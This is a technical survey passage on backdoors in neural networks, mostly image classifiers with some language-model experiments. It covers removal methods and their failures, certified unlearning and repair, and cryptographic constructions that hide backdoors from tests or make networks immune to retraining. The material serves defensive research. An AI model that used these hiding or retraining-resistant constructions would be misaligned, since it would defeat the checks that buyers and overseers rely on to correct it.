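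|---|---|---|---|
| Highest fidelity | 66% | 58% | 0.52 |
| Second highest | 59% | 53% | 0.51 |
| Entry labelled as an example | 76% | 59% | 0.45 |
| Lowest attack success | 41% | 25% | 0.30 |

A fidelity of 0.52 means the backdoors were much less than half removed, because a program that returned every model unchanged would have a fidelity of about 0.43. The leaderboard's MMLU averages imply that about three in seven of the models had no backdoor, and each of those has a fidelity of about 1 if the program leaves it alone. The entry that weakened the backdoors most brought the models down to 25% on MMLU, which is what random guessing achieves on questions with four options.

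Results on images were far better. One method reached a fidelity of at least 0.94, but it corrects the suspect network's activations at run time instead of retraining the network. It makes these corrections with a second network trained on 288 image classifiers, half of them with known backdoors.

Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal is still an unsolved problem and that current methods cannot guarantee it. Even a perfect fidelity score would only mean that the planted trigger had stopped working, which is removal in the modest sense.

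SEAM tries to remove a backdoor by retraining the network in two steps. It first trains the network on clean images with random labels, so that the network forgets both its proper task and the backdoor. It then retrains on a small set of correctly labelled images, which should restore only the proper task. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects by Preimage Synthesis* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares SEAM with its own method, giving SEAM clean images equal to 1% of the training data. In one CIFAR-10 test, SEAM reduced accuracy from 93.6% to 44.0%. Across the paper's main tests, networks treated with SEAM correctly labelled only about 35% of triggered images. This measure is stricter than attack success, because any wrong label counts as a failure, not just the attacker's target. SEAM would probably do better with more clean data, but a buyer with plenty of data might not have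 needed to buy a network.

### Backdoors that come back

A low attack success rate says how the network responds to the original trigger now. Two studies from 2024 looked for what remained underneath.

Min and colleagues tested five backdoor removal methods on BackdoorBench, a shared benchmark, using four kinds of attack and three image datasets. All five first reduced the attack success rate to low levels. Brief further training on a few triggered images then raised it to an average of about 82% for a leading pruning method and about 85% for a leading fine-tuning method. Clean networks did not acquire a backdoor this way, so the repaired ones must have kept something of the original backdoor.

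One procedure did last. When Min and colleagues fine-tuned the networks on images with the real trigger and the correct labels, the success rate stayed low even after the further training. Most buyers couldn't do this, because they don't know the trigger, but the comparison helps to explain the failures. Consider the networks on the straight line between the cleaned weights and the backdoored ones:

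W(s) = (1 − s) · W_cleaned + s · W_backdoored

The other methods left the network close enough to the backdoored end of this line that further training could return it there. Training on the real trigger moved it further away. Min and colleagues built a defence that trains on reconstructed triggers instead, and in their tests it kept the attack success rate low after further training. The defence presumably depends on how good the reconstructions are.

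*Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (2024) compares the internal activations of the backdoored network and the cleaned one. Its "backdoor existence coefficient" measures how similar the trigger's effect is in the two networks at each layer, then averages the results. The coefficient stayed high for a range of defences, although the attack success rate was low.

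The network's ability to relearn the backdoor quickly matters only if the buyer trains it again. If the buyer keeps updating it with data from users, a few poisoned examples might be enough to restore the backdoor. But Min and colleagues could also reactivate the backdoors without changing any weights, by altering the triggered images further. Such a network would pass a count or a sampling test that used the original trigger. That result would be correct for the original trigger, even though an altered version still worked.

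### Certified unlearning

The alternative to testing the result is to use a procedure that comes with a proof. Certified unlearning starts from a network trained on a dataset D and removes the influence of some of its examples, S. The network should end up almost as if its owner had trained it without S from the beginning. Let A be the training algorithm and U the unlearning algorithm, both of which may use random numbers. The guarantee is that for every set T of possible networks,

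Pr[U(A(D), D, S) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D without S) ∈ T] + δ

and that the same inequality holds with the two probabilities exchanged. These symbols mean something different from NPAQ's. There, ε is the relative error of a count on one network, and δ is the risk that the counter exceeds it. Here, both limit the difference between two probability distributions over whole networks, and smaller values make the two harder to tell apart.

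Let T be the set of networks in which a particular trigger works on more than 10% of images. Suppose training without the poisoned examples produces such a network one time in 1,000. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, unlearning produces one with probability at most e · 0.001 + 0.0001, or about 0.28%. This bound holds even if nobody knows the trigger, because the inequality covers every T.

Certified unlearning comes closer than any other guarantee to the ambitious meaning of removal, that the network behaves as though nobody had poisoned it. However, S must contain all the poisoned examples. If the owner misses some, the guarantee compares the result with a network whose training data still included them. The owner also needs to know how the network was trained and, in many versions, to have the original data. A buyer who has only the finished network has none of this. Benign retraining does not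 qualify as certified unlearning, because nobody has proved the required inequality for it.

The early proofs were for simple models such as logistic regression, where training has a single best solution. Extending them to deep networks usually requires restrictions on training or added noise that can lower accuracy, so people use faster methods without a certificate. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested several of these on image classifiers and language models in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*. Even with the exact set of poisoned examples and a fairly large amount of computation, the methods failed to remove the effects of several kinds of poisoning.

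Besides measuring the model's mistakes, they added random noise to some training images and checked after unlearning whether the model still carried a statistical trace of that noise. Like the backdoor test that Sommer and colleagues use to check whether a company has deleted data, this test can show that unlearning failed but not that it succeeded. Complete retraining without the poisoned examples does satisfy the definition, with ε and δ both zero, but unlearning is meant to avoid the computation this requires.

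### Provable repair

Ma and colleagues instead prove a property of the repaired network's outputs. Their tool, ProRepair, takes a list of inputs that the network gets wrong and changes the weights until the network gets them all right. In their backdoor experiments, the list contained 50 images with the trigger, each with its correct label.

ProRepair splits the network into early layers, which turn an image into a list of features, and last layers, which turn the features into a label. It keeps the last layers fixed. For each listed image, it looks for a small box in feature space where the last layers provably give every point the correct label. It then trains the early layers to move the image's features towards the centre of that box. Once the features are inside the box, the label must be correct.

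For 50 images, this proof adds little to running the repaired network on them and checking the labels. Whether the repair extends to other images has to be tested. Ma and colleagues tested 24 combinations of network, dataset and attack. On triggered images outside the list, the repaired networks gave the correct label about 70% of the time on average, with results ranging from 29% to 98%. Before the repair, the figure was never above 13%. Accuracy on clean images fell by less than two percentage points on average, and each repair took less than three seconds.

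An earlier provable method in the same comparison guarantees that it will correct the listed images, but not that the network will stay accurate on clean ones. On one traffic-sign network, it corrected all 50 listed images, but accuracy on clean images fell from 97.6% to 5.4%.

ProRepair can also prove that every input in a continuous region gets an acceptable output. In one test, it did this for all 36 aircraft collision-avoidance networks, while the best earlier method did so for eight. For backdoors, however, Ma and colleagues repaired networks only for individual images. A proof for all images with a white square would have to cover 775 free pixels, and it would need a definition of the correct label even for random static.

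Provable repair needs triggered images, so only people who have caught the attacker's inputs or planted the backdoor themselves can use it. These are the same people who could use the procedure that lasted in Min and colleagues' tests. Ma and colleagues measured correctness and speed but not whether the backdoor returns, so it is unknown whether a repair based on 50 images would last as well.

### Certified training

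Someone who collects training data from untrusted sources can limit the damage before any backdoor exists. *PECAN* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2023) divides the data into separate parts and trains one network on each, so a poisoned example can affect only one network. For each input, a verifier checks each network to see whether any trigger up to a stated size could change the label it assigns. Networks that fail the check abstain, and the others vote.

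Suppose 71 of 100 networks vote for "7", 12 vote for the runner-up, and 17 abstain. In the worst case, all 17 would vote for the runner-up, leaving a margin of 71 − 12 − 17 = 42. Each poisoned example can switch at most one network's vote from the winner to the runner-up, which reduces the margin by two. The answer is therefore safe against at least 20 inserted or deleted training examples combined with any trigger of the stated size, even if a tie would go to the runner-up. Altering an example counts as one deletion and one insertion, so 20 changes correspond to ten altered examples.

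This guarantee is deterministic, so it has no δ. Earlier certified defences were probabilistic and could require training thousands of new models for a single prediction, although the same models can be reused for a limited number of predictions by making each guarantee stricter.

PECAN's drawback is that it often gives no answer. In a test on malware detection, the attacker poisoned 0.1% of the training set and could change three features of each program. An undefended network let through 67% of the triggered malware, and PECAN let through 2.2%. But PECAN abstained on 68% of the triggered malware and on 56% of the ordinary test set. It classified only 42% of the ordinary test set correctly, compared with 98% for the undefended network. When the researchers made PECAN answer every time, it let through 25% of the triggered malware.

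On MNIST, PECAN reduced the attack success rate from 85% to 0.5% and abstained on only about a fifth of the images. However, the setting that worked best there made PECAN identical to an older defence that certifies nothing about triggers.

PECAN certifies one prediction at a time. Its certificate limits what poisoned data can do but doesn't remove anything from a network. PECAN also requires control of training from the start, so a buyer can't apply it to a network that a vendor has already trained.

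## Backdoors that tests cannot detect, and removal without detection

A buyer who receives a finished network can only test it or change it, and an attacker can plant a backdoor that no practical test will find. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved this under standard cryptographic assumptions. In the paper's example, a bank hires a contractor to train a network that approves or refuses loans. The contractor keeps a secret key and can use it to get any application approved by changing a few unimportant digits, such as the last digits of the amount requested.

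### What "undetectable" means

The definition compares an honest training procedure with the attacker's procedure, which returns a network together with a key. A test is any program A that examines a network and answers 0 or 1. The backdoor is undetectable if every test that runs in polynomial time satisfies

|Pr[A(honest network) = 1] − Pr[A(backdoored network) = 1]| ≤ a negligible amount

"Polynomial time" means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of a security parameter n, roughly the length of the key. "Negligible" means that, as n grows, the difference shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or the inverse of any other fixed power of n.

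The strength of this guarantee for the attacker depends on the test's access to the network. A black-box test can only submit inputs and read the outputs, while a white-box test has access to the weights and so to the complete description of the network.

Goldwasser and colleagues use digital signatures to hide a backdoor from anyone who can only query the network. A signature is a string that only the holder of a private key can compute for a given message, but anyone can check it with a public key. The attacker adds a component to the network that treats part of the input as a signature on the rest, and overrides the output if the signature is valid. Without the private key, no efficient program can use queries to find even one input on which the altered network and the original differ. The method works with any training procedure and assumes only that there are one-way functions, which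 are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Someone who reads the weights might still recognise the signature checker.

Counting all the inputs that receive a label would not expose such a backdoor either. In a simplified version without signatures, the added component checks n yes-or-no conditions, and a random input meets all of them with probability 2⁻ⁿ. For n = 100, that is about one input in 10³⁰, far too few to affect an estimate with NPAQ's margin of error.

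Goldwasser and colleagues hide a backdoor from tests that can read the weights by using random Fourier features, a method in which the first layer's weights are random and only the last layer is trained. The attacker runs the prescribed training on the customer's data, but draws the first layer's weights from a distribution with a hidden regularity. Adding the key to an input flips the sign of every first-layer output, which changes the label. An efficient test that detected this regularity could also be used to solve certain lattice problems, which concern short vectors in a high-dimensional grid and which cryptographers believe are hard even for quantum computers. The paper gives a similar construction for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, under a different assumption.

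### Networks that further training cannot change

The 2022 paper also shows how to make any network immune to gradient descent. The attacker runs three copies of the network in parallel and adds a unit that outputs their majority vote. A small change to one weight can affect at most one copy, so it never changes the output. The gradient is therefore zero for every weight, and retraining on any data leaves the network unchanged. The proof covers any error computed from the network's outputs, but not weight decay, which does not depend on them.

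A buyer would probably become suspicious if retraining changed nothing, but the signature backdoor can survive while the rest of the network trains normally. Clean inputs never contain a valid signature, so in a typical design the checker's weights receive no error signal, much like the weights connected to the always-black corner of an MNIST image. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open to what extent backdoors hidden in random features can survive further training.

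### What this implies for confirming removal

The theorems do not apply to a tester who knows the trigger. Someone with the key to the random-features backdoor can add it to 10,000 fresh inputs, before and after a repair, and count how many labels change. The usual sampling limits apply to this count. For the signature backdoor, the tester needs the private key, because each input requires its own signature.

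Without the key, no efficient check for a random-features backdoor can be both sound and useful. A polynomial-time verifier must approve honest and backdoored networks almost equally often, so if it never approves a backdoored network, it must also reject nearly all honest ones. A polynomial-time extension of Pham and Sun's verifier to these triggers could remain sound only by returning "unknown" for almost every network of this type.

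Retraining does not make the backdoor detectable. If an efficient test could distinguish a retrained backdoored network from a retrained honest one, then retraining followed by that test would distinguish the originals, which the theorem rules out. A buyer should therefore expect equally reassuring test results whether or not the vendor planted a backdoor. Only someone who holds a key could provide evidence that retraining works against this kind of backdoor.

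NPAQ's solver may take exponential time, so it is not an efficient test in this sense, and the theorem does not rule out that it could find a valid signature by search. But finding one quickly would break the signature scheme, so the solver would probably time out. The attack also needs an input large enough to hold a secure signature, typically several hundred bits. The images in the NPAQ experiments have only 100 pixels, so this attack would not fit.

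### How hard the question is in the worst case

Even if no cryptography is involved, searching for triggers can be harder than ordinary verification. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* considers a fixed set of pixels, a finite list of values for each, and a target label. The question is whether

∃ pattern ∀ inputs: the network gives the target label to the input with the pattern on it

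For ReLU networks, this problem is Σ₂ᴾ-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems that can be stated as one "exists" followed by one "for all" and a quick check. Certifying that no small perturbation changes one image's label needs only the "for all", so it is one level lower in the polynomial hierarchy. Unless the hierarchy collapses, which few computer scientists expect, no method can always settle the trigger question with a polynomial number of calls to such a robustness verifier.

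The proof turns a logical formula into a network, as the hardness proof for counting does. The trigger's pixels encode the variables quantified by "exists", and the rest of the image encodes those quantified by "for all".

Checking every possible black-and-white patch of 3 by 3 pixels in a known position takes 512 calls to a verifier, but checking every 10 by 10 patch would take about 10³⁰. The definition also requires the pattern to work on every permitted input, so the answer "no" would not rule out a trigger that works on 99% of them.

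According to the 2026 paper, the complexity theorem and the cryptographic theorems do not imply each other. The cryptographic theorems are the more serious obstacle for a buyer because they concern networks that an attacker can deliberately produce, while the complexity theorem concerns only the worst case.

### Observers with unlimited computing power

An observer with unlimited time could forge any digital signature. In July 2026, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, described a backdoor that even such an observer can hardly detect. The construction needs three conditions:

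- The first layer is a matrix A of normally distributed random numbers that training never changes. It turns n input values into a much smaller number, m.
- The later layers can learn freely, as long as they neither stretch nor shrink distances too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, such as pixel values.

The attacker picks a key z, a list of n entries that are each +1 or −1, and then draws A in such a way that Az is almost zero. For every input x,

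A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax

so the network gives almost the same output for x and x + z. The attacker can produce such a colliding pair for any input. This is a different power from the one in the loan example, because the key does not let the attacker choose a label. A count of inputs that receive a target label would not measure it.

Bogdanov and colleagues prove that the total variation distance between honest and backdoored networks is at most about √(m/n), leaving aside constants and logarithmic factors. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two training procedures give to any event. It limits detection as a hypothesis test: for any detector,

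false alarm rate + miss rate ≥ 1 − total variation distance

With a million inputs compressed to 1,000 values, √(m/n) is about 0.03. If that were the exact distance, a detector that flagged 5% of honest networks would miss at least 92% of backdoored ones, however long it ran. The bound is nearly tight, because planting a key slightly lowers the expected sum of the squared entries of A, and a test based on this sum gains an advantage of order √(m/n).

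An observer with unlimited time could find z by trying all 2ⁿ lists, but could not tell whether anybody planted it, because honestly generated random matrices very probably contain such lists too. The attacker's advantage is knowing z, because under the lattice assumption no efficient program can find a pair that collides nearly as closely as the attacker's.

These networks are a problem for the ambitious meaning of removal because, even before any repair, they are statistically almost the same as honest ones, but an attacker can exploit them. Replacing the first layer with the buyer's own random numbers would make z useless, since z has no special relation to the new matrix, but the buyer would then have to retrain the later layers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggested in 2022 that customers could supply the random numbers from the start, which works only if the contractor can prove that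 the training used them.

The experiments are small, and the theorem does not fully cover them. In a network for pictures of clothing, the first layer compressed 784 pixels to 256 values, so √(m/n) is 0.57 and the bound guarantees little. In separate tests on a single layer with n = 100 and m = 10, the planted key gave a vector Az of length 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, while the best of three search algorithms reached 0.03. Bogdanov and colleagues acknowledge that with keys this strong, the backdoored networks are no longer statistically close to honest ones. They think efficient tests might still fail to tell them apart, but have not proved it.

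They also report that people without the key to the lattice-based backdoor from 2022 can efficiently find stronger adversarial changes than the key provides. An undetectable backdoor can therefore give its owner little advantage over other attackers.

### Backdoors learned from poisoned labels

Most attacks tested on real networks plant the backdoor by changing labels in the training data. Kaneko (October 2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that this method cannot give an attacker the kind of advantage that a signature key does.

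Kaneko describes the trigger with a rule V, where V(x) = 1 if the input x carries the trigger and V(x) = 0 otherwise. The attacker trains a network on m examples labelled according to V. Nothing else in the training, including the random numbers and the architecture, may depend on V. The examples must come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the attacker wants the backdoor to work.

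Suppose the backdoor fails on at most a fraction ε of the triggered inputs and activates on at most a fraction ε of the others. Then anyone can approximate V(x) by running the network on x and checking for the planted behaviour, with error on at most a fraction ε of inputs. The attacker's training procedure is therefore an algorithm for learning V. A defender with m labelled examples from the same distribution can run the same procedure and learn V about as well.

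The attacker therefore has no secret advantage. If V is easy to learn, the defender can reconstruct it with no more examples than the attacker used, and if it is too hard to learn, poisoned labels cannot install it. Making V depend on a password does not help, because the defender can read a password in the input, and a password stored in the weights can only have come from the labels.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the trigger depended on one secret position in the input, the attack success rate and the defender's accuracy rose together. When recognising the trigger required solving a lattice cryptography problem, neither the attacker nor the defender did better than chance.

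The theorem assumes the defender already has labelled examples of triggered inputs. Kaneko suggests that these could come from deliberate attempts to break the model or from investigations after an attack, but the buyer in the access-control story has neither. A defender who has such examples can already use them to measure the attack success rate after retraining. Reconstruction also lets the defender recognise triggers not among the examples. Kaneko also states that the results do not cover detecting or removing a backdoor.

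A reconstructed rule V′ could replace the trigger's pixels in an NPAQ formula, and NPAQ would then count the inputs that have V′(x) = 1 and get the target label. But V′ is reliable only on inputs like the examples, and it could be completely wrong on random static, which makes up most of the inputs in such counts. Fresh samples from the same source as the examples would make a better test.

Kaneko's theorem is consistent with the one by Bogdanov and colleagues. Their attacker makes the random numbers in the first layer depend on the key, which Kaneko's definition of poisoning excludes. They also ask whether an observer can detect tampering in a network, while Kaneko asks whether a defender with examples can learn the trigger. A defender who obtained a single pair x and x + z could find the trigger z by subtraction, even if the network showed no sign of tampering.

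| Backdoor | How the attacker plants it | Tests that fail to detect it | What triggered examples reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature, 2022 | Extra component in the network | Efficient tests with query access | Nothing that helps to make new triggers |
| Random features, 2022 | Random numbers in the first layer | Efficient tests with access to the weights | The key, from one input and its original |
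| Colliding pairs, 2026 | Random numbers in the first layer | Nearly all tests, even with unlimited time | The key, from one pair |
| Poisoned labels | Training data | No general theorem | The trigger rule, from as many labelled examples as the attacker used |

### Answering without asking about the suspect input

A buyer who cannot tell whether a network has a backdoor may still be able to use it safely. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes methods that neutralise backdoors without looking for them. For some tasks, the user runs the network on random inputs instead of the input of interest and works out the answer from the results, a technique known as random self-reduction.

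Suppose the correct rule is h(x) = 2x + 1 for numbers between 0 and 10. The user knows the rule is a straight line, but not which one. The vendor's network follows the rule almost everywhere but returns 100 for the input 4. The user queries two random points to get a safe answer for 4, say 7 and 9, and gets 15 and 19. The line through these results rises by 2 per unit, so its value at 4 is 15 − 3 · 2 = 9, which is correct.

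A random point could also have a corrupted answer. If the network is wrong on 5% of inputs, at least 90% of pairs consist of two correct answers. The user repeats the procedure with 15 pairs and takes the median, which can be wrong only if at least eight pairs contain a wrong answer. The probability of that is about 0.003%. The attacker can't defeat this method by corrupting more inputs, because the network would then fail an ordinary accuracy test.

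When the input has many dimensions, the user draws two points on a line through the input of interest, and each point on its own must look like a uniformly random input. Points chosen evenly along the line would not meet this requirement. In a 100-dimensional ball, the inner half of each radius lies in a region with only 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the volume. An attacker could corrupt that region without affecting the measured accuracy, and half the points chosen evenly along a line from the centre would fall into it. Goldwasser and colleagues give a sampling method that avoids this problem.

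For n input values, they prove that for every input x*, including one that the attacker chooses,

Pr[ |answer − g(x*)| > δ ] ≤ a negligible amount

where g depends on the task but not on the suspect network. The theorem requires that the inputs are uniformly distributed over a convex region and that the correct labels are close to a linear function. The network has to be accurate to within δ/(20n) on most inputs, which the user can check with labelled samples. This is demanding, because with 100 input values, an error of 0.001 in the network could become an error of 2 in the answer. A similar method works for polynomials, but the errors grow much faster with the degree.

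These methods leave the backdoor in the network, where it still affects anyone who queries it directly. For some tasks with yes-or-no inputs, Goldwasser and colleagues can produce a clean replacement. The correct rule must be close to a weighted combination of parity patterns (whether an odd or even number of certain inputs are on), each with a weight of at least τ. The user uses the suspect network only to identify these patterns and estimates their weights from trusted data. The resulting function has almost the same distribution whichever sufficiently accurate network the user starts from. Like certified unlearning, this comes close to removal in the ambitious sense, but it does not need a list of poisoned examples.

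The theorem covers decision trees with only a few questions, among other rules. For these trees, cleaning the suspect network can take less computation than known methods of learning from scratch, but the network has to be extremely accurate. With 128 inputs and trees of up to seven questions, the theorem applies only if the network is wrong on at most about 1.7 inputs in a million.

In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues proposed averaging the network's answers over noisy copies of an input, which defeats triggers much smaller than the noise. The 2024 paper explains that this defence is weaker because an attacker who targets one input can also corrupt the network's answers on all the inputs around it, including the noisy copies. Random self-reduction avoids this by querying points across the whole input space.

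It requires the task to have structure. If the correct labels followed no pattern, the user would learn no more from querying the suspect network than from labelled examples, and cleaning the network would take about as much data as training a new one. Nobody has shown that handwritten digits fit any of the families covered by these theorems, and images of digits are far from uniformly distributed. The guarantee therefore does not cover the digit classifiers on which researchers have tested NPAQ and retraining.

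### When the attacker chooses the task

Goldwasser and colleagues contrast their oblivious setting with a game between an attacker and a defender that Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte and Xu analysed in 2024. In that game, the attacker chooses the task, including the correct labelling rule, and the defender must recover the true label of a randomly chosen input. The defender can read the weights but has no correctly labelled data. In the oblivious setting, the attacker chooses the input but has no influence on the task, and the defender only needs an accurate rule that does not depend on the backdoor.

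Christiano and colleagues prove that defence is possible for some kinds of function and not for others. Their impossibility proof uses obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that it still works but its code reveals as little as possible about how. An attacker can use obfuscation to hide a backdoor even from a defender who reads every weight. Kaneko notes that the backdoors with no defence in this game arise when the attacker chooses the function directly, which an attacker who only poisons training data cannot do.
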